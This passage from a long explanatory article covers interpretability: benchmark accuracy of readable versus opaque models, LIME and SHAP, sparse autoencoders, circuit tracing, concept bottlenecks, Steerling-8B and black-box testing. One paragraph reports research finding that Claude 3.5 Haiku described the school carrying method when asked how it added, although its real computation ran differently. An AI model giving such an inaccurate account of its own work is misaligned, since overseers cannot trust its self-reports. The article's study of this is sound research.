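| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 1,185 | 1,183 |
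| Linear models | 988 | 33.8% | 1,070 | 435 |

The EBM is 58th of 99 entries, many of which are the same model with different settings. XGBoost is 105 points ahead, so it should beat the EBM about 65% of the time. TabPFN-3.5 is 605 points ahead and should beat the EBM about 97% of the time.

The improvability figures give a rough idea of how large those wins are. If TabPFN-3.5 had an AUC of 0.880 on a yes-or-no problem and the average improvabilities for classification applied, XGBoost would have an AUC of about 0.864, the EBM 0.860 and the linear model 0.839. Real datasets vary widely around these averages, but an Elo gap of several hundred points can correspond to a difference of 0.02 in AUC.

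An EBM loses more accuracy in regression. XGBoost should beat it about 84% of the time, and even the random forest has a slightly higher rating. The EBM's regression rating is very uncertain because it is based on only 13 datasets, and its error bar extends 190 points downward.

The EBM entry is also harder to read than a single EBM because it averages the predictions of several. When GAMs predict a number, a developer can average their curves to get another GAM, but averaging predicted probabilities generally doesn't give a GAM because the formula that turns a sum into a probability is nonlinear. The EBM with default settings scores 1,192 overall, 62 points below the tuned average.

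Linear models are 266 points behind the EBM, a much larger gap than the one between the EBM and XGBoost. A lender who replaces a linear model with an EBM therefore gets most of the benefit of switching to boosted trees and can still read the model. The choice of readable method also mattered a great deal in the regression results of Billa and colleagues.

### Do all methods perform alike on tables?

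Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most machine learning algorithms tend to have similar accuracy on tabular data. TabArena's results support this for EBMs and boosted trees on classification problems, where the 95% error bars for the EBM and XGBoost overlap, but not for linear models, which do much worse on many datasets.

Foundation models weaken the claim further. The first TabPFN, released after Rudin and colleagues made the claim, could handle only about a thousand rows. The model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) can handle a million and is well ahead of tuned boosted trees on TabArena. A 2021 comparison in which a GAM matched the best opaque model is therefore weak evidence that it would match the best one now.

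Foundation models lead by less on less orderly data. BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tasks such as predicting outcomes at a hospital missing from the training data, or predicting later cases from earlier ones. In the version that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, TabPFN-3.5 leads XGBoost by 264 Elo points, compared with 500 on TabArena. Prior Labs report that averages of tuned conventional neural networks still do best on the grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. The BeyondArena leaderboard has no EBM entry, so it doesn't show whether the EBM's disadvantage also shrinks.

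These results also don't refute Rudin's argument about noisy problems, since noise limits what any model can gain and an average over 51 datasets is weak evidence about a particular one. A hospital or lender can measure the gap on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving on to GAMs and then to more complex models, and checking how much each step improves predictions. A foundation model is a useful last step because it needs no training on the new data. If it is barely more accurate than the GAM, giving up readability would gain little accuracy.

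### Credit scores and rearrest

In 2018 FICO ran a public contest using about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. It asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, but Rudin's team entered a readable one instead. Their model grouped related features into small models that people could examine separately, then added up the results. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin reported that the best opaque models had an accuracy advantage of less than 1%, which was within the margin of error from random sampling.

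A gap that small could easily go undetected in a contest of this size. An accuracy of 70% measured on 2,000 held-out applicants has a standard error of about one percentage point. Testing both models on the same applicants makes the comparison more precise, but a real difference of half a point would still be hard to detect.

In his 2001 reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley also drew on credit scoring, describing a scorecard that performed comparably to a neural network with 2,000 weights. The comparison shows that an experienced designer could make a scorecard competitive with the networks of the time, but it is a single case, reported by someone whose company sold scorecards.

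Comparisons with COMPAS are better known. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), used the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County to predict rearrest within two years:

| Model | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Score based on a 137-item questionnaire | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 features | 66.6% |
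| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 7 features | 65.2% |

The three-line arrest rule described earlier also predicts about as well as COMPAS, which shows that a long secret questionnaire adds little accuracy beyond a person's age and criminal record. COMPAS is secret but probably not too complex to understand, so such results are weak evidence that readable models can match opaque ones, though people often cite them for this. The last row is better evidence. A support vector machine of this kind can draw a curved boundary between the two groups that nobody could easily read from its numbers, yet it did no better than logistic regression with the same seven features.

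All of these studies assume that the researcher already knows which models are readable. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this assumption in two public-policy settings. They measured how well people could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked them how well they thought they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that people could understand black-box models as well as they understood supposedly interpretable ones.

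One reason they suggest is that extra information about a model can confuse people, as it did in the apartment experiments. Their result undermines charts that score trees high and networks low on interpretability without testing either on users. The two kinds of model still aren't equivalent for every purpose, because someone who can guess an opaque model's next output may have no way to look through the whole model for errors like the one about asthma.

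### Images, sound and text

The gap is much larger when the inputs are pixels, sound waves or words. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, Yann LeCun and colleagues (1998) reported that a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of raw pixels, misread 12% of the MNIST handwritten digits, while a neural network designed for images misread less than 1%. The gap is this large even though, as Rudin and colleagues have pointed out, almost any method may do well on MNIST.

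Small color photographs are harder. CIFAR-10 contains photographs from ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 40% right. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) reported 99.5% for a large neural network first trained on other images.

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 isn't very readable either. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers, and the classifier has one weight per number for every class. A person can do the arithmetic, but the redness of a single pixel near the corner doesn't indicate whether the picture shows a cat, so in Lipton's terms the classifier is not decomposable.

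A comparatively transparent way to predict the next word in a text is to count which words followed the previous four words in a large collection of writing. Anyone can look up the counts behind a prediction, although the table may have millions of entries. Researchers evaluate such models by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

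On a standard collection of newspaper text, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues (2011) reported a perplexity of about 141 for a refined version of this method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported 20.5 for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3 was trained on far more text and the two studies prepared the test text differently. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a table of counts still has to fall back on shorter sequences, because most sequences of five words never occur in the collection.

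In speech recognition, neural networks replaced systems that described sounds with thousands of overlapping bell curves. Those systems were not readable either, so the improvement in accuracy doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable system.

Seet and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the type of data. They consider GAMs competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but weaker when a prediction depends on combinations of many features. They also say that decision trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Photographs present both difficulties, because a cat appears as a pattern across thousands of pixels and can be anywhere in the picture.

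These figures apply to models that people can read from input to output. Rudin and colleagues argue that designers can make part of an image-recognition neural network's reasoning readable without losing accuracy. Such networks still have many opaque layers, so they don't show that a GAM or a small tree could recognize a cat.

### The DARPA chart and the measured results

The chart that Rudin criticized comes from the announcement of DARPA's research program on explainable AI. It shows types of model along a smooth curve, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin objected that the chart has no units or data and that such a chart might depend on unfair comparisons. For example, testing a tree algorithm from 1984 against a neural network from 2018 would show little about what readable models can achieve today.

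The TabArena results partly support her. The EBM, a readable model, beats the random forest, an opaque one, overall, by 81 Elo points with tuning and by 192 with default settings. This contradicts the curve, on which every readable model is less accurate than every opaque one. The curve is closer to the truth at the ends of the scale, where linear models are near the bottom of the leaderboard and the networks at the top are among the hardest to read.

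Unequal tuning can easily create or hide a gap between a readable and an opaque model:

| Comparison on TabArena | EBM | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with default settings | 1,192 | 1,209 | 17 |
| Both tuned and averaged | 1,254 | 1,359 | 105 |
| Only XGBoost tuned and averaged | 1,192 | 1,359 | 167 |
| Only the EBM tuned and averaged | 1,254 | 1,209 | −45 |

A researcher who tunes only the EBM could report that the readable model is no less accurate, while one who tunes only XGBoost could report that it is substantially less accurate. Both results would reflect the uneven tuning as much as the models themselves.

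The measured accuracy cost also depends on the choice of datasets. Erickson and colleagues rejected more than 95% of the datasets they examined, including 183 of the 196 in one earlier benchmark. Some had errors that leaked the answers, and others came from images or were not real prediction tasks. Billa and colleagues use a different collection and drop datasets with too many missing values, because most of their readable methods cannot handle them directly. A hospital with many missing values in its records may therefore get different results.

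Small differences in rank at the top of the leaderboard mean little. TabPFN-3.5 is 98 Elo points behind Kumo-Tabular, but their error bars overlap. Prior Labs also found that Google's TabFM had slightly better improvability than TabPFN-3.5 mainly because of two datasets, one on contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on Polish company bankruptcies. Both models had AUCs above 0.997 on those datasets. Five of the seven people who wrote the 2025 TabArena paper also contributed to TabPFN-3.5, so it is somewhat reassuring that two rivals rank above it.

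Interpretability is harder to measure than accuracy. Billa and colleagues approximate it by the number of nonzero weights in a linear model and the size of a decision tree. They acknowledge that such measures cannot be compared across different kinds of model, so the horizontal axis of a chart like DARPA's has no common scale. They also count k-nearest neighbors as interpretable. This method predicts from the most similar past cases, which is easy to explain, but a person may have to search thousands of records.

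Finally, almost all benchmarks use fixed datasets. Rudin and colleagues object that in practice people examine a model's results, clean the data or change what they measure, and then retrain, as in the manhole project. Benchmarks cannot include accuracy gained this way because every entrant must use the same data. They also cannot show how often experts would find something worth correcting, and the manhole project is only one example.

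## Explaining neural networks after training and building readable ones

When no scorecard or GAM comes close to a neural network's accuracy, a developer can explain the network's outputs after training, try to decode its internal activity, or train it so that part of it is readable. Lenders and hospitals that use opaque models on tables of data can also explain outputs after training, and much of the dispute about such explanations concerns this use.

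### LIME: a simple model around one case

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains one output at a time, in four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, such as loan applicants with a little more or less debt. For a text it deletes random words, and for a photograph it blanks out random patches.
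2. Query the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy at distance d from the original gets the weight exp(−d²/w²), where w sets the width of the neighborhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on close copies count most.

With two features, the last step means choosing the numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ that minimize

> sum over copies of: weight × (model's output − b₀ − b₁ × late payments − b₂ × debts)²

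The explanation consists of b₁ and b₂. LIME never uses the model's internals, so it also works on hidden models, as long as the user can choose the inputs. Outsiders cannot do this with COMPAS.

The explanation can depend heavily on the width w. Consider the two-unit loan network from earlier and a borrower with one late payment and debts that take 10% of her income, for a total s of 1.0. Suppose LIME varies only her debts. If the neighborhood is so narrow that only copies with debts up to 20% affect the fit, the slope is +0.5 for each extra tenth of income. That is correct, because paying off the last of her debts does count against her in this network. If copies with debts from 0% to 90% have about equal weight, the slope is −0.54, which wrongly implies that paying off those debts would help her. The LIME software has a default width, but nothing in her case determines the right one.

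LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. At first, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier, but only 3 did after they saw that LIME highlighted the snow.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains an output by dividing the difference between it and a baseline output among the features. It uses the Shapley values mentioned earlier. For feature j out of p features, the formula is

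> φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of: [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people's records. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The φ values add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output.

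With two features there are only two orders. For simplicity, suppose the "other people" are a single reference borrower with no late payments and debts of 20%. The usual applicant has one late payment and debts of 45%. The two-unit network gives these totals:

| Late payments | Debts | Total s |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 2.0 |
| Hers | Reference | 1.5 |
| Reference | Hers | 0.8 |
| Hers | Hers | 0 |

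Changing the late payments first lowers the total by 0.5, and changing them second lowers it by 0.8, so they are assigned the average, −0.65. Her debts are assigned the average of −1.2 and −1.5, which is −1.35, so they are the main reason for her low score. But if the reference borrower has no debts, late payments are assigned −0.9 and debts −0.6, which makes late payments the main reason. The scorecard's explanations also depended on the baseline, but anyone could see its points.

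People often read such numbers as advice, which can mislead them. If we compare the earlier borrower, who has debts of 10%, with someone identical except for debts of 45%, SHAP assigns +1.0 to her low debts, the whole difference between their totals. She might conclude that even lower debts would help, but paying off the rest would reduce her total from 1.0 to 0.5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers every method that, like SHAP, assigns credits that add up to the difference from the baseline and explains the sum of two models by adding their explanations. For moderately rich classes of model, someone who knows only these credits may do no better than guessing when predicting how the model responds to a small change in a feature. Running the model on changed inputs can show that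 response directly.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin objects to explaining opaque models when they are used for important decisions. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of an opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the user doesn't know which one. Anyone looking for mistakes also has to check two models instead of one.

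The argument works best against explanations of a whole model, because an explanation of one decision can be exact without making the model redundant. Near the applicant with debts of 45% of her income, the two-unit network is s = 4.4 − 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂, and a narrow LIME fit would recover this formula. The lender would still need the network, because the formula is wrong for many other borrowers. It also becomes wrong for this applicant if her debts fall below 30% of her income, and LIME's output doesn't show this limit.

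An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a formula based on race could approximate a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica mistakenly concluded from such a formula that COMPAS itself depended on race. She prefers to call these formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

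Some explanations are also too incomplete to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Both indicate which pixels matter, but neither shows why those pixels suggest a dog rather than a musical instrument.

### Testing explanations by using them to predict

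In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much of a model an explanation conveys. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature. For SHAP, the curve for age shows the average credit SHAP gives to age for people of each age. They then added up the curves, as someone reading the plots might do, and checked how closely the sum matched the model's outputs on held-out data.

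The researchers used 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. SHAP's curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and LIME's for 54%. LIME's slopes tend to be too small, and its figure rose to 76% when the researchers rescaled each curve.

The same curves can also predict the real outcomes. *Partial dependence* curves, included in this comparison, show a model's average output if everybody had the same value of one feature. These are the average AUCs on held-out data:

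| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of the four kinds | 0.917 |
| GAM trained on the data | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves, added up | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves, added up | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 |
| LIME curves, added up | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view, though they don't claim to settle the matter. The opaque models were more accurate than the GAM by 0.017, and their SHAP curves showed almost as much about the outcome as the GAM did. A user of an opaque model with explanations would therefore keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would show.

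Their own theorem weakens this conclusion. They prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model, measured by squared error. The sum misses only the effects of combinations of features, which no set of one-feature curves could show. They attribute the opaque models' advantage over the GAM to the same combinations. The GAM's curves describe the whole model, whereas a hospital that chose an opaque model with SHAP curves would get the extra 0.017 but couldn't see where it came from.

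The borrowers who repay only if they have exactly one of two features (living in the north or having a fixed rate) are an extreme case. Neither feature predicts repayment on its own, so both curves are flat and together predict 50% for everyone, although the model is always right. SHAP correctly gives region +25 percentage points for a northerner with a variable rate and −25 for one with a fixed rate, but a reader can't infer the rule from either number.

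The theorem applies only when features are independent, which is rare in real data. SHAP's curves reproduced the models better than partial dependence curves did on the real datasets, but slightly worse on artificial data with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset because the partial dependence curves failed so badly for its support vector machine that this case dominated the averages. Their figures therefore don't show how bad an explanation can be.

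Users may not notice when an explanation is bad. The two researchers deliberately damaged explanations to test whether existing quality measures could detect it. Two measures that reward giving most of the credit to a few features usually rated the damaged version higher. The researchers also found that the LIME software stores its regression coefficients under one label and sign-reversed copies under another. Reading the more obvious label reversed the sign of every feature's contribution.

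### Decoding the numbers inside

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's activations, the numbers that its units output while processing an input. A single unit often has no clear meaning because of superposition, so they search for directions in the space of activations that do have one.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that finds such directions. Let h be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list z and then tries to rebuild h from z:

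> z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)
>
> ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimize

> ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding h. The second keeps most entries of z at zero for each input. Developers also fix the length of the directions in W₂, since otherwise training could shrink the entries of z and lengthen the directions to compensate. In the earlier example of three topics packed into two numbers, a successful autoencoder would recover separate entries for legal language, cooking and the color red. Researchers call these entries features and name each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

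In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature was active for descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers set its activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The list of features was incomplete. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

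*Circuit tracing* tries to find how features lead to one another for a single prompt, which a list of features doesn't show. Researchers first train a replacement for part of each layer, using sparse features to imitate the original. They then run the prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weak connections. The remaining graph is a hypothesis about the original network, which they test by changing features in that network.

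Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

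The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs capture only a fraction of the computation. The method takes as given which earlier words the network uses at each point, so it doesn't explain why the network uses those words. It also took a person hours to interpret a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

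Circuit tracing can therefore confirm that a particular step contributed to a particular answer. It can't yet give a complete account of everything a large language model might do, which someone would need in order to rule out a harmful behavior. The researchers in the pneumonia project decided against using their neural networks for a similar reason.

### Hopes and doubts about decoding

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was hopeful about the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared its long-term aim to an MRI scan that could reveal a model's problems, and set a goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027.

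Researchers at Google DeepMind were less optimistic about sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A simple linear classifier worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built from autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those new kinds of request. The team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

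*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that found two further problems with autoencoders. Those trained from different random starting points found different features, and partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, builds readable models as an alternative, so it has a reason to emphasize such results. Still, if a partly random autoencoder can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and got it.

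By the end of 2025 some specialists had lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should work on problems where partial understanding is useful, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still worth pursuing. The two sides disagree more about research strategy than about what is currently known, since neither claims that anyone can fully read a large model.

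A language model can also write out its reasoning, but this text is another output, not a record of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the approximate sum and one computing the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. Ordinary training rewards plausible text and correct answers but doesn't require the description to match the calculation.

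### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* makes part of a network readable by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who popularized the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict human-chosen concepts first and the final answer only from those concepts:

> input → concepts → output

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. The last step can be a weighted sum, which a doctor can read like a scorecard. If the network predicts a bone spur that isn't there, the doctor can correct that value and see how the predicted severity of the arthritis changes.

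Concept bottleneck networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on knee X-rays. The best one misclassified about 20% of photographs of 200 bird species, compared with roughly 18% for an ordinary network. The designers also needed labels for every concept in the training images, and those labels are expensive to collect.

The concepts may carry more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call *concept leakage*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a number labeled "sports" that might also encode gender. A reader could calculate exactly how much this number affects the output and still misunderstand why. A bottleneck also doesn't explain how the network detects the concepts in the first place, so the doctor can see that it detected a bone spur but not how it did so from the pixels.

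### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the intermediate steps readable instead. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. The models were transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Each unit had only a few connections, rather than the many it would have in an ordinary transformer, so a person has far fewer paths to follow.

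One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this task, two units in the first layer detect a quotation mark and its kind. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the current position. The model then outputs the matching mark.

To check such a circuit, the researchers fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they disabled the circuit instead, the model failed. This check is stronger than the one for Dallas because it shows the circuit is sufficient for the task as well as necessary. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

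However, the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. The tasks they studied were also simple and had a clear right answer. The researchers have begun to link sparse models to ordinary ones, hoping the sparse models can help explain the ordinary ones, but these results are preliminary.

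### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied a concept bottleneck to a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. The results below come from the company's own account, published in August 2026.

Steerling's concept layer sits just before the final step, which gives each possible next word or word piece a score. In most language models, that step uses a long list of numbers h in which nothing has a name. Steerling divides h into three parts:

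> h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + leftover

Each concept has a direction, as in a sparse autoencoder, and an activation between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly it is present. The final step is linear, so a word's score is the exact sum of the contributions from every concept and the leftover. Here is how the score for "mortgage" might break down (the figures are invented):

| Source | Contribution |
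|---|---|
| Named concept: home buying | +1.2 |
| Named concept: formal tone | +0.3 |
| Unnamed concept 52,117 | +1.2 |
| Leftover | +0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 |

The model has 33,732 named concepts and about 101,000 unnamed ones, but at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once. The unnamed concepts capture information that the named ones miss, and training penalizes overlap between the two groups. The leftover holds whatever neither group captures. The developers switch it off at random during training so that the model relies on it less.

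Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for a language model, so Guide Labs generated one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the remaining clusters, and another model then used the list to label about 11 billion passages for training.

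Such a process could give convincing names to meaningless clusters. To check for this, Guide Labs showed nine people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they recognized a single concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated names without knowing their source. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The automatic names therefore seem reasonable where a clear concept exists, but a substantial minority of the clusters may not have one.

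The company also reports that 87.6% of the output scores come from concepts rather than the leftover. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it isn't the readable share of the model. In the invented example it would be 90%, although named concepts supply only half of the total. Removing the leftover would automatically raise the figure to 100%, but when Guide Labs tried this, the model's performance fell so much that they kept the leftover.

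### Does readability get cheaper with scale?

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure the penalty the layer imposes. The tests covered ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and models like Steerling, which fill in blanks within short blocks of text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the penalty is small and stays fixed as models get larger, while its measures of interpretability improve.

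Part of this is arithmetic, because the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the network grows. The layer's share of the parameters falls from 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling. The evidence about performance is less clear. For left-to-right models, the researchers estimated that the lowest error reachable with unlimited resources was 1.19 with the concept layer and 1.86 without it, which would suggest that the constraint eventually makes models much better. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the paper notes that the concept layer handicaps the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The results from small models therefore can't establish how the layer affects performance at much larger sizes.

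Extrapolating from the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the measured 2.72. Predictions of its interpretability were mixed. Steerling's overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. That was better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based only on total computation, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a more detailed formula that had fitted the small models more closely.

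Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. This holds for the average of six models before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests:

| | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning (seven benchmarks) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 (OLMo 2 7B) |
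| After instruction tuning (six benchmarks) | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 (Llama 3 8B) |

Before tuning, Steerling is 11% below the average and 23% below the best model. After tuning, it is 26% below the average of the five models in that comparison. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the table doesn't show how Steerling compares with the best small models of 2026.

The gap also doesn't show how much readability reduces performance, because none of the other models is simply Steerling without its concept layer. They differ in training data and computation too. Guide Labs also blames some of Steerling's weaknesses on ordinary training mistakes. In the first stage, the developers hid too many words at a time and used data with too little mathematics and code. Later training repaired some of the damage. The most informative test would be for an outside team to train two 8-billion-parameter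 models on the same data, one with the concept layer and one without.

### The network below the concept layer

The concept layer explains only the last step of Steerling's computation. Nearly all of the other 96% of the parameters belong to a large transformer that produces h and is as opaque as those in other language models. A user can see that "home buying" added 1.2 to the score for "mortgage", but not what led the network to activate that concept. If the model makes a calculation error, the layer might list "arithmetic" and "interest rates" without showing which step went wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges this and doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model.

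Two other tools give limited information about what lies below. One estimates how much each word of the prompt influenced the output by comparing the word with a blank. Most models weren't trained on inputs with missing pieces, so their responses to them may be arbitrary, which is a problem for methods like LIME. Steerling was trained to fill in blanks, so the comparison is more meaningful. The other tool finds training passages similar to the output, but as the paper says, similarity doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

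Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts control what the model writes, by adding a concept's direction to the activations in lower layers. After the first stage of training, about a third of the tested concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added them. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such changes, and its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2 on a measure that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Before this extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16.

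## Testing a model from its inputs and outputs

People can test Steerling by asking it questions and checking its answers, even though nobody can read the transformer inside it. Testers have checked ordinary software this way for decades. *Black-box testing* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the method as choosing test cases using only the functional specification. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, published by ISTQB, which certifies testers, likewise refers to the specification and excludes the internal structure.

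Both definitions describe the tester's method, not the program, so even the programmer who wrote a payroll program can black-box test it.

The 29119 series contains the main international standards for software testing. Its part on test techniques (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021) covers random and metamorphic testing as well as older methods such as equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) explains how to apply the series to AI. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) had already identified the main difficulty, that testers often cannot tell what the right output is.

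### Equivalence classes and boundary values

The loan scorecard gives 2 points if debts take under 20% of income, 1 point for 20–39%, and none for 40% or more. A programmer turns this into a function, and a tester has to check it without trying every possible number.

*Equivalence partitioning* divides the inputs into ranges that the function should treat alike, and tests at least one value from each. *Boundary value analysis* adds values at the edges of the ranges, where programmers often make mistakes. Suppose the programmer wrote "20% or less" instead of "under 20%" for the top range:

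| Debts | Correct points | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 19% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 (wrong) |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 39% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

Tests at the middle of each range (10%, 30% and 60%) miss the mistake, but the test at 20% catches it. Checking the edges of the ranges also shows that the specification gives no points value for debts of 39.5%.

One test of handwritten code can stand for a whole range of inputs because the programmer probably wrote one line for that range. If the function is right when debts are 30% of income, it is probably right at 25%. A tester can't assume this about a learned model. In the two-unit loan network, the formula changes when debts reach 20% and 30% of income for a borrower with one late payment, 10% and 30% for a borrower with none, and 10% and 50% for a borrower with two. These thresholds came from training and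 aren't in any specification, so a tester without the weights could find them only by trying many values.

The specification of a learned model is mostly a set of examples. A lender, for instance, trains a model because it can't write down a rule for who will repay. It has the records of past borrowers and a few requirements that can be stated as rules, such as that the output must lie between 0 and 1 and that a missing age must not crash the program. Conventional testing techniques work well for these requirements.

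They also help testers choose conditions to cover. A tester of a driving system can't list the boundary values of "photograph of a road", but can list kinds of weather, lighting, road, traffic and speed. Four values of each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. *Pairwise testing* covers every combination of two values, such as fog with heavy traffic, and needs only 16 well-chosen tests here. Those tests may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist.

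### The test oracle problem

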